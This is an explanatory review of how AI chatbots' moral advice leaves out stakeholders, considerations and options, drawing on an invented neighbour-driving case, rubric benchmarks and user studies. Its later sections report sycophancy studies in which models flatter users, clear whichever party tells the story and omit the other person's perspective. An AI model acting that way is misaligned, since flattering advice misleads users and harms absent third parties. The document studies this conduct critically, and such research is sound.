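# Omitted stakeholders and missing considerations in AI moral advice

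## What it means for moral advice to leave something out

Moral advice answers the question of what someone ought to do when the interests or claims of others are at stake. People have long sought it from friends, clergy and newspaper columnists. Many now also ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) reports that they often consider AI more trustworthy than other people. Moral advice can go wrong by including something it shouldn't, such as a false statement or a cruel suggestion. It can also go wrong by omitting a person, a reason or a course of action that belonged in it, in which case there is no faulty sentence for the reader to notice.

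### The neighbour's driving

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot whether she should report her elderly neighbour to the licensing authority because his driving has become dangerous. The chatbot replies that driving matters a great deal to an old man's independence, and that he may become isolated without a licence. But it adds that other road users never agreed to the risk he poses to them, and that nobody can undo a death, whereas family and taxis can make up for some of the lost independence. It concludes that she should report him.

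This is a decent answer, but the chatbot left out three considerations. The neighbour's disabled wife depends on the car. The user has promised the neighbour that she would speak to him before anyone else. And he could take a voluntary driving assessment, which might show that he is safe to drive after all or persuade him to stop.

The wife is a stakeholder, meaning any person, group or animal whose interests the decision affects, even if nobody mentions them or they cannot speak. The promise is a consideration, a fact or principle that counts for or against an option. The assessment is an option, a course of action open to the person who asks. An omission is a stakeholder, consideration or option that the answer leaves out and that could have changed the advice or how the user should carry it out. A commission error is something false, harmful or irrelevant that the answer contains. The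 chatbot would have made one if it had told the user that the law obliges neighbours to report, in a place with no such law.

The definition covers facts that the user typed into her question and the chatbot ignored. It also covers facts she left out but the chatbot could have asked about, such as who else relies on the car or whether she had already said anything to him.

Suppose a reviewer, who could be the user, a professional or another AI model, checks the answer before anyone relies on it. The reviewer confirms that driving matters to old people's independence and that other road users bear a risk they did not agree to. The reviewer can check every claim this way and find nothing to correct, even though the advice is still poor.

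The last sentence is arguably false, since if the user ought to speak to him first, she should not simply go ahead and report him. But the recommendation follows well enough from the reasons the chatbot gave, and a reviewer who tests it against those reasons will pass it. To fault it, the reviewer has to bring in the promise or the wife, neither of which the chatbot mentioned. That means starting from the situation and working towards the answer, as auditors do when they look for what is missing from a company's books. This does not come naturally, because people and animals learn more readily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect.

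### The standard of completeness

A text is incomplete only relative to a standard for what it should contain. A telephone directory isn't incomplete for lacking recipes, because nobody expects it to have them. For moral advice, the standard is a list of what a good answer should contain, either written down or in the reviewer's head.

Noticing each of the three omissions in the neighbour case takes different knowledge. Only the user and the neighbour are likely to know about the promise. Anyone living on the street might know about the wife, and a stranger could at least guess that somebody else uses the car. Only someone who knows that such assessments exist would notice that the assessment is missing. So a doctor, a friend and the user could read the same answer and each notice a different omission, or none.

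Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, a philosophical paper on artificial moral advisers, give a reason to doubt that anyone could write the list down once and for all. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, they hold that no single algorithm guarantees moral action in every context, and that people have to pay close attention to the morally salient features of each situation. They also distinguish two ways of learning from an adviser. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his authority, but if he points out of the window, she can see the rain for herself. They want AI advisers to work in the second way. This only partly helps with omissions. If an adviser points out the other road users but not the wife, the user can judge the road users' claims for herself but is no closer to thinking of the wife.

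Written standards exist, such as the duties of respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist who scored possible responses to a case on these four duties. The paper also points out that medical ethicists disagree about general principles and even whole ethical frameworks, so they may disagree about whether a missing consideration is relevant. A list this general can also be too coarse to reveal an omission. The chatbot's answer covers the neighbour's autonomy and the harm to others, and the word "justice" does not by itself bring a disabled wife to mind.

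There is also the opposite problem, that one can always add something. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on bias in research, describes this problem in literature reviews. Journals limit their length, so no review can cite all the relevant work, and a rule that punished people for harmful omissions would seem to create endless obligations. Moral advice has the same problem, since the neighbour's decision affects the garage that services his car, the friend he drives to chess twice a year, and whoever might buy the car.

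This is why the second half of the definition counts an item's absence as an omission only if adding it could change the advice or how the user should carry it out. Leaving out the assessment is clearly an omission, since it may be better than reporting. The promise probably doesn't change the recommendation, but it means the user should talk to him first. The wife's needs could change either the advice or how the user carries it out. Perhaps the user should still report, after helping to arrange other transport, or perhaps the assessment becomes the obvious first step. Leaving out the garage's lost income is not an omission, because no sensible adviser would say anything different because of it.

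What counts as an omission depends on how "could" is read. If it is read loosely, everything counts, because one can always imagine circumstances in which the garage matters (the owner is about to go bankrupt, and he is the user's brother). Reading it as "would" is too strict, because that excludes considerations an adviser ought to weigh even if they turn out to be outweighed. A workable reading between the two is that an item counts if a careful adviser, given the facts the user has or could easily find out, might give different advice after considering it. Careful advisers will still disagree about borderline cases.

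### Counting hits and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a reviewer catches omissions. The detection rate is the share of real omissions that she flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete answers that she flags as incomplete.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 answers, of which 20 are missing one thing each and 80 are complete. She flags 15 of the 20 incomplete answers and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 complete ones. Her detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, and her false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who flagged every answer would score 100% on both. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since a reviewer who flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 answers without finding a single omission.

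The reliability of a flag also depends on how common omissions are. If only 20 answers in 1,000 had one, the same reviewer at the same rates would flag 15 of them along with 98 complete answers, so nearly seven in eight flags would be mistaken. People who get that many false warnings may well stop reading them. Both rates also depend on the standard of completeness, because anyone who thinks the promise is trivial will count a flag for it as a false alarm.

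### Omission bias

Psychologists use "omission" in another sense that is easy to confuse with this one. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm through action more harshly than equal or even greater harm through inaction. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard example, a scenario from Ritov and Baron in which a disease kills 10 out of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill between 0 and 10 out of 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine when it would kill 5 in 10,000 accepts twice the risk of death to avoid being the one who acts.

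AI models show something similar. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) put 218 dilemmas to eight models, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its suffering. The first version asks whether you will have the friend do it, and the second asks whether you will stop him when he is about to. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen a suffering deer in one version and a dead one in the other, so it cannot have been guided by what happens to the deer. The paper counts this double "no" as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and within each model family the larger model showed less of the bias. The models were mostly small or old, and the researchers had picked dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. The average rate was 30% on the dilemmas they kept, but about 12% on a random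 sample of those they rejected.

Omission bias is a preference about what to do, whereas an omission in moral advice is something the adviser didn't mention. The chatbot in the neighbour case recommended action, but its answer still has three omissions. Another chatbot might give a complete answer that mentions the wife, the promise and the assessment, yet show omission bias by advising the user not to act only because that feels safer.

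The two may be connected in how people judge the adviser. According to the lecture on research bias, most people probably regard selective citation as fairly innocuous, partly because it could be unintended and partly because leaving material out seems less serious than putting misinformation in. The lecture presents this as a guess about scientific reviews. If it holds for moral advice, reviewers will forgive an omission more readily than a false sentence that does the same damage.

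### How people rate AI moral advice, and how far they follow it

This matters in practice because people generally neither think poorly of AI moral advice nor ignore it.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares human and AI answers to twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered the same questions in Appiah's style. Raters who did not know the source of each answer found the two about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. Laypeople preferred it most strongly. A small panel of clergy and academics chose it in 55.5% of cases, a preference that could be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues report that Dillion and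 colleagues had already found that people rated advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans or from Appiah.

People are warier of AI advice before they have read it. In the main experiment, with 642 participants, those who saw only the dilemma wanted the AI's advice in 27% of cases. Participants who read both answers chose the AI's in 47% of cases when the answers were correctly labelled and 54% when they were unlabelled. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from the wording, because the question changed from whose advice people would like to receive to which advice was more useful.

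Such ratings provide little evidence about completeness, because the raters were asked to judge usefulness and nobody asked them what was missing.

Meincke and colleagues warn that lay raters may miss subtle flaws, and that their participants judged the advice's substance and writing together. The writing may have a large effect on ratings. In an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing the source, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to style. A fluent answer that leaves something out could presumably be rated just as highly.

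The fullest evidence on what people do after receiving AI moral advice comes from Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In the first study, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced classic dilemmas, many of them about sacrificing one person to save others. AI advice that appealed to moral rules multiplied the odds of the rule-following choice by 1.75. Advice to choose the best overall outcome had no detectable effect. The second study, with 754 participants, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping someone, which are closer to the neighbour case. Selfish AI advice multiplied the odds of a selfish choice by 1.65, and altruistic advice cut them by a quarter. An average participant facing an average dilemma would therefore choose selfishly about 37% of the time without advice, 50% after selfish advice and 31% after altruistic advice.

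Advice can also affect whether people stick with a decision they have already made. In Wolff's fourth study, 356 participants chose first and heard the advice afterwards. In everyday dilemmas, the estimated chance of sticking with a selfish choice was 93% when the advice supported it and 76% when the advice opposed it. The advice had little effect on altruistic choices. Across the studies, labeling the advice as AI or human made little difference. However, ChatGPT wrote all the advice in the first study, so that study compared labels rather than advisers.

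In *Justification optional*, a preregistered experiment with 1,269 participants, people accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons than when it came without. If omitting every reason does not make people less willing to accept advice, omitting one of several probably won't either. People may not notice that the advice has influenced them. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a 2023 study whose participants did not believe that the model's advice had swayed them, although it had.

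These experiments measure whether people follow advice, and none of them deliberately left something out of the advice to test whether participants would notice. Wolff's participants also always chose between two given options, so the results cannot show how often people would follow advice that left out a better third option, such as the driving assessment.

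## AI answers compared with philosophers' lists of considerations

Measuring what an answer omits requires a written list of what a complete answer would include. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and paid 53 people with a background in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write a list of criteria for each dilemma. The lists contain 23,018 criteria in all.

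A person wants advice in 59% of the dilemmas, and in the rest an AI system has to decide something itself, such as how much help to give the pupils of a chess academy. The models' answers scored almost the same on both kinds (72.6 and 71.9 out of 100), so the pooled results are a fair guide to how the models score on moral advice alone.

### How the experts wrote a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. For MoReBench, an expert read a dilemma and wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, each testing a single point that a judge could mark yes or no. The criteria had to cover every important consideration without overlapping. They were also supposed to be general enough that most good answers would meet them, whatever their conclusion.

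The expert gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. An answer that misses a +3 criterion is fundamentally flawed or incomplete, while a +1 criterion is a nice extra. Negative weights mark faults, and −3 marks actively harmful advice. The expert also assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions: identifying relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing the considerations against each other, helping the person act, and avoiding harmful advice. Identifying considerations accounts for 39% of the criteria, and avoiding harmful advice for only 8%.

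A second expert then reviewed the rubric, with instructions to add anything important that was missing before rewording, splitting or deleting what was there. The research team checked the result.

But the lists have omissions too. The one rubric that Chiu and colleagues print in full is for a case in which the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit or turn back after Alex, the strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The twenty criteria cover the grant money, the researchers' reputations and the future patients whom the research might help. They don't cover what Alex wants, whether someone who is mildly confused can decide, or the option of having part of the team take Alex down, so an answer that raised these points would get no credit for them.

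### Scoring an answer

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and the size of the weight of every negative criterion it avoids. Its score is this total divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs.

Suppose the woman who asks about her elderly neighbour's driving has mentioned his wife and her own promise, and the chatbot gives the same answer as before. Five invented criteria might score it like this:

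| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the danger to other road users | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Considers that his disabled wife depends on the car | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Considers the promise to speak to him first | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests a voluntary driving assessment | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Advises her to disable his car secretly | −3 | Avoided | 3 |

The weights add up to 13 and the answer earns 6, so it scores 6/13, or 46%. Adding a sentence about the wife would raise the score to 9/13, or 69%. A blank reply would get 3/13, or 23%, because it contains no harmful advice. A blank reply would earn much less on real rubrics, since fewer than one criterion in ten is negative. The paper's formula can produce scores below zero, but its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, which this calculation follows.

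The judge makes mistakes, but apparently no more than a person does. On 7,176 answer-criterion pairs, it agreed with a human expert slightly better than a second expert did. The judge scored 77 and the second expert scored 75 on F1, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100.

### What the answers contained

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked for reasoning and a decision, but not for a full list of considerations. On average, the final answers met 69% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, 65% for weighing them, 72% for clarity, 73% for helpfulness and 85% for avoiding harm. The models were therefore better at avoiding harmful advice than at identifying relevant considerations, but avoiding harm is also easier because an answer can do it by saying less.

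The identifying scores ran from 58% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 76% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. Answer length explains some of this difference. The two Claude models wrote the shortest answers, at just over 2,000 characters compared with an average of 4,900, and had the two lowest scores. Among the other models, which all wrote at least 4,000 characters, longer answers did not clearly score higher.

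The 31% figure for the identifying dimension doesn't measure the share of important considerations that the models omitted. That dimension also covers other things, such as stating one's assumptions, and the experts filed some considerations under other dimensions. The Himalayan rubric, for example, lists the future patients under weighing. Many criteria with a weight of +1 must also be too minor for their absence to count as an omission. The results are broken down by dimension but not by weight, so they don't show how many of the missed criteria were critical.

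It is also not clear that people would do better. To test the rubrics, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas and were told to consider all relevant affected parties. Their best efforts averaged 0.53 for one side and 0.55 for the other. If those figures are on the same scale as the models' average of 72 out of 100, the experts left out more than the models did. But the experts had less space to write, and the problem with the printed formula makes the scale somewhat uncertain.

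### When the models write the list

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that MoReBench gave people and models different tasks. The philosophers listed what matters in a case, while the models answered it, and people don't include everything they know in an answer. So Zhu and Lazar had each model do the philosophers' task by writing a rubric for each of 100 of the dilemmas. The same AI judge then checked whether the point behind each human criterion appeared in the model's list. The table compares the weighted score of each model's lists with that of its ordinary answers.

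| Model | Its own list | Its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three are large commercial models, and the other four are small ones that can run on a good home computer. The eleven main models scored between 63 and 75 across all 500 public dilemmas. Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73, above the 66 that Chiu and colleagues report for Opus 4.1, but GPT-5.4 scored 70, below GPT-5's 73.

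The models' lists also contained many criteria that the philosophers' lists did not. Zhu and Lazar counted a criterion as unique to one side only if two methods agreed. The first method converted each criterion into a string of numbers representing its meaning, and treated two criteria as the same if their numbers were similar enough. In the second, GPT-5.4 read both lists and picked out what was unique to each. Zhu and Lazar applied these methods to the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have the most unique criteria. They found 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the humans had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

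That ratio overstates the models' advantage in spotting who and what is at stake. Almost half of the models' unique items (2,559) concern practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or linking the reasons to the conclusion. The ratio falls to about 1.6 when that category is excluded for both models and humans. For consequences, harms and benefits, where one would expect to find most neglected stakeholders, the humans had slightly more unique items than the models (917 against 878). Longer lists also have more chances to include unique items. In another sample, GPT-5.4, which was also the judge, wrote 36 criteria per dilemma to the humans' 23 and had the highest ratio of any model, 4.44.

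In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The philosopher's list included the possibility that the other band members are blameless, which GPT-5.4's list omitted. The journalist's possible bias as a lifelong fan and the suggestion to consult an editor were only on GPT-5.4's list. Each list lacked something that could have changed the advice, so a reviewer would do better using both lists than either one alone.

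### Whether the human criteria are too specific

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were unfairly hard to meet. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against MoReBench's own rule on generality and propose new wording for those that failed. A second model reviewed the changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the models' average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

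Some failed criteria do point to missing considerations, but an answer can also fail a criterion about something it did consider. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The human criterion asks whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane" environment for the dog. A similar criterion from GPT-5.4's list asks whether the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The judge failed an answer on the first criterion but passed it on the second, so the answer had considered the dog. Across 5,181 such pairs, in which a human and a model criterion made the same or nearly the same point, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4% of the time.

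The 44% figure is less certain because GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three AI judges that Zhu and Lazar compared. All three agreed on a failure for only 23.8% of the human criteria.

The rewritten criteria may also be too coarse to reveal an omission, as the word "justice" was in the neighbour case. One human criterion required the answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version is about the practical implications of refusing, including treatment options and future care. An answer that never mentions the therapist fails the old criterion but can pass the new one. This may do no harm here, because the therapist's difficulty would rarely change the advice, but similar rewording could hide a more serious omission. The five models that Zhu and Lazar checked, two of them small, met between 94% and 97% of the rewritten criteria,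 so these criteria will not catch many omissions.

### Knowing a consideration and leaving it out

If a model's list captures 88% of the human criteria but its answers meet only 68%, the model is probably leaving out some considerations that it can list. However, there are reasons to think the real gap is smaller than 20 points.

An ordinary answer had to meet the criterion, but a list only had to contain an entry making the same underlying point, even if it described a failure or a bad outcome. The judge might therefore accept a catch-all entry such as "considers everyone affected" as covering the neighbour's wife, even though the model had not identified her. The small models' scores are another reason to suspect that the test is easy to pass. LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81%, only eight points behind the best, though this could also mean that very small models can identify nearly as much of what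 matters as very large ones, as Zhu and Lazar believe. Scoring lists written for the wrong dilemma would help to settle this, but Zhu and Lazar report no such check.

Their other measure, which relies on numerical similarity alone, gives a much lower figure. By this measure, 46.5% of the distinct points in the human lists had no close match in the models' lists. It errs in the opposite direction because, as Zhu and Lazar warn, it can fail to match the same concern expressed in different words. The share of human considerations that the models can list may lie anywhere between the two results.

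The matched pairs offer a better estimate because the judge used the same question for both versions. Each pair contains a point that both a philosopher and a model listed, and answers covered the model's version 89.4% of the time. Assuming that each answer came from the model that wrote the list, roughly one in ten of these shared considerations was on the model's list but missing from its answer.

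"Knowing" could also mean two things here. The model may have considered the wife while answering and left her out, or she may not have come up until someone asked for a list of at least twenty criteria. MoReBench gives some evidence for the second. Chiu and colleagues scored both the working that models write before they answer and the answers themselves. The working met fewer of the identifying criteria than the answers did, at 69% against 76% for the larger Qwen3 model and 64% against 70% for DeepSeek R1. If models often considered something and then dropped it, the working should have met more. (Companies such as OpenAI and Google show only summaries of their models' working, so the comparison is less informative for those models.) The figures are averages, and a model may still drop particular items, or consider something without writing it down. But they suggest that a user who wants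 to know what an answer has left out has good reason to ask for a list separately.

Zhu and Lazar also defend the models by arguing that moral reasoning is "not a matter of enumerating as many considerations as possible" and that it involves organising the relevant ones into a coherent case. This is surely right. A list of 23 considerations would be tedious advice for someone asking the question about the neighbour. But good selection would keep the consideration about the wife and drop the one about the garage, and neither study tested whether the models' answers left out important considerations or minor ones.

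One experiment in *MoReBench* shows how much a model's recommendation depends on the reasons it is given. The researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with an argument written by an expert. The models changed their choice in at most 10% of cases when the argument supported their original choice, and in 81% to 92% of cases when it supported the other option. A whole argument for the other side is much more than one missing consideration, but models that depend so heavily on the reasons they are given may well have recommended something else if the missing considerations had been included.

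### Moral packaging

All these results come from dilemmas in which somebody has already picked out most of what matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, call this moral packaging. They surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that test the moral competence of language models, and found that almost all of them present scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. They found only one that gave models a raw stream of information to search. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The percentages are rhetorical, but the criticism is directly relevant to omissions, because an adviser overlooks someone at the stage of noticing what matters.

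The extended version of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers present moral cases. They keep only details whose moral importance is obvious and cut anything that might distract from them. Words such as "steal" or "lie" signal what is at stake, and the story ends in an explicit choice. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so they take the remaining details to be important.

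A packaged version of the neighbour case might read: "Your elderly neighbour has become a danger on the road, but his disabled wife depends on the car, and you promised to speak to him first. Should you break your promise and report him?" A real user is more likely to type three rambling paragraphs about the hedge her neighbour drove into, her own bad week and the council's slow replies to letters. Partway through, she might mention waving to his wife as he lifted the wheelchair into the boot, and the chatbot would have to infer from this that the wife depends on the car.

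MoReBench's dilemmas are much closer to the first version. They average 195 words, and the researchers had a language model lengthen many of them by adding conflicting loyalties, professional risks and time pressure, with a yes-or-no question at the end. The models' score of 69% for identifying considerations therefore measures how well they repeat and develop considerations that the dilemmas mostly state already. The score could be lower on the messages people actually send.

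### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this in two experiments, published in full in 2026. In the first, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 scenarios from earlier research. Each named the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and said what other information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. Four of the six models did better than the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse. By the paper's estimates, the best model, GPT-4o, would win about 58% of such comparisons.

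The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with the morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also took part, and 586 new raters compared the responses. This time no model beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 41% of its comparisons with the human responses, down from about 53%. Gemini 1.5 Flash won about 45% and DeepSeek's V3 model about 47%. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a clear judgement, so their weakness seems to be in identifying what is relevant.

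The drop is moderate, and packaging may not be the only cause. The new scenarios were also unpublished, whereas the old ones may have been in the models' training data. The human responses were not typical, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. The raters were lay people with no list to check against, so if both responses overlooked a stakeholder, the raters would not have marked either one down. They rated the philosophers' responses no higher than those of lay people, perhaps because the philosophers noticed no more, or because the raters could not tell that they had.

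The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and results on later models are mixed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that irrelevant material in a prompt can change a model's moral judgements and even lead it to endorse immoral behaviour. According to Zhu and Lazar, the shifts exceeded 30% even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

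Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, first on their own and then with an unrelated emotional story, a set of irrelevant details or an old chat about something else added. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the overall meaning of the lists stayed much the same. Lazar is an author of this paper, the survey, the reply to MoReBench and *Discerning What Matters*, so the more pessimistic and the more optimistic findings come partly from the same person.

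The new result shows that the models' lists are stable, but not that they are complete. A model that overlooked the wife in both versions of the neighbour case would look consistent. If it named her in the clean version but omitted her in the noisy one, the overall meaning of a long list might barely change. GPT-5.4 wrote the new cases, and the researchers favoured those whose vocabulary most clearly signalled a moral theme. Those words remained in the noisy versions, which made the cases easier in one respect than those in *Discerning What Matters*.

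None of this covers facts that the user never typed. An adviser can learn those only by asking. Snoswell and colleagues found just three papers out of 69 that tested whether a model recognises when it needs more information. The experiments by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues give some grounds for optimism, since four of the six models beat lay people at naming further information that might matter in the published scenarios, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in the new ones too. But the researchers had directly asked the models to name such information. A chatbot advising the woman with the dangerous neighbour would have to ask, unprompted, who else uses the car.

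## Affected parties who are absent from the conversation

Unless a chatbot asks questions, its information is limited to the people the user mentions and how the user describes them. In a quarrel, the user nearly always mentions the other party but tends to leave out that person's side: why they acted as they did, what they stand to lose, and what they would say about the user. Users may not mention animals or future people at all, and neither group can give its side.

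Suppose the elderly neighbour had typed the question instead. He might write that the woman next door dislikes him because of a dispute over a hedge, that he has driven for sixty years, and that his wife can't get to the hospital without the car. He might then ask whether he should tell the neighbour to mind her own business. A chatbot might well sympathise with him as readily as with her, and each answer would then leave out most of what the other person would have said.

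### The same quarrel from both sides

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with whoever tells the story. They took 1,591 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had cleared the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and 11 models then judged both versions, saying only whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

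A model that clears whoever is speaking has probably given little weight to the other party's case. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, so they couldn't say that neither person had done wrong. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) also found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details, and that counting only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If GPT-4o dropped the detail that made a narrator look bad, a model that cleared him judged the version it read correctly.

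That is a flaw in a test of flattery, but it also happens in real life, because people leave out details that make them look bad. An answer that fits the user's account can therefore still misjudge the quarrel. So the 48% includes both cases where a model ignored facts it was given and cases where it could have done better only by asking for more.

Newer models still clear both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using both the consumer apps and the developer interfaces that nearly all such studies rely on. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs through its developer interface but in only 43% in its app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app. Wang's criticism applies to these rates too, since the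 stories came from the same set, but it hardly affects the comparison between app and developer interface. Results from developer interfaces may therefore not reflect what ordinary users receive.

### What the answers contain about the other person

One-word verdicts don't show what an answer mentions. The best evidence on what answers mention comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. Sycophancy here means agreeing excessively with users or flattering them.

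The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models approved in 87% of the answers that took a clear stand, compared with 39% for human advisers. Many of those requests have little to do with morality (one asks how to be more confident when making friends). The second set, 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, is closer to moral advice. Voters had found the poster at fault in all of these posts, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them.

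In an experiment reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as one over a sibling they hadn't invited to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. GPT-4o also labelled every reply for whether it mentioned anyone besides the user and whether it considered that person's perspective. Its labels agreed with those of two experts 85% to 94% of the time. The approving chatbot mentioned other people less often than the critical one, and it considered their perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies.

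The two labels measure different things. A reply that calls Sarah unreasonable counts as mentioning her, even though it leaves out her side. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer names everyone involved would approve that reply.

These counts don't measure how often ordinary chatbots leave out the other side, because the researchers' instructions produced the difference. A chatbot told to find the user at fault will naturally talk about the person he wronged. Cheng and colleagues also gave the same conversations to unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which approved of the user nearly as often as the approving chatbot did. They may well have omitted the other person's perspective about as often too, but the comparison covered only approval.

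Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a million randomly sampled real conversations, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. One common pattern was that Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships, according to the company, as quoted by Willison (2026). These rates are lower than the 51% on Reddit posts, but most people who ask for guidance are presumably not in the wrong, and the classifier was designed to detect a lack of pushback rather than neglect of an absent person.

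### How users responded

People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of the letters written after an approving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters of those written after a critical one.

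Cheng and colleagues suggest that approving replies may discourage users from repairing a conflict by narrowing their attention to themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that people who are told they did nothing wrong see no reason to apologise. Distinguishing the two would require comparing replies that reach the same verdict but differ in whether they include the other person's perspective.

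Moral advice can mention the person most obviously hurt and still leave out someone else with a stake in the decision. In one of the written dilemmas, a man spends Christmas at his brother's home and tells his parents, and then his siblings, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who miscarried three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the day after hearing the news. The approving reply mentions her and praises the man for being considerate of her loss. It omits a consideration, an option and a stakeholder that the critical reply includes: he broke the news in her home, he could have told his parents privately at a better time, and the decision was also his wife's to make.

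Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Similar shares spontaneously described the approving and critical chatbots as objective or unbiased (7% and 8%, respectively). The approving replies scored well despite leaving out the other side, but this doesn't show that people like omissions, since the critical replies also told participants that they had behaved badly.

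### Why nobody corrects the account

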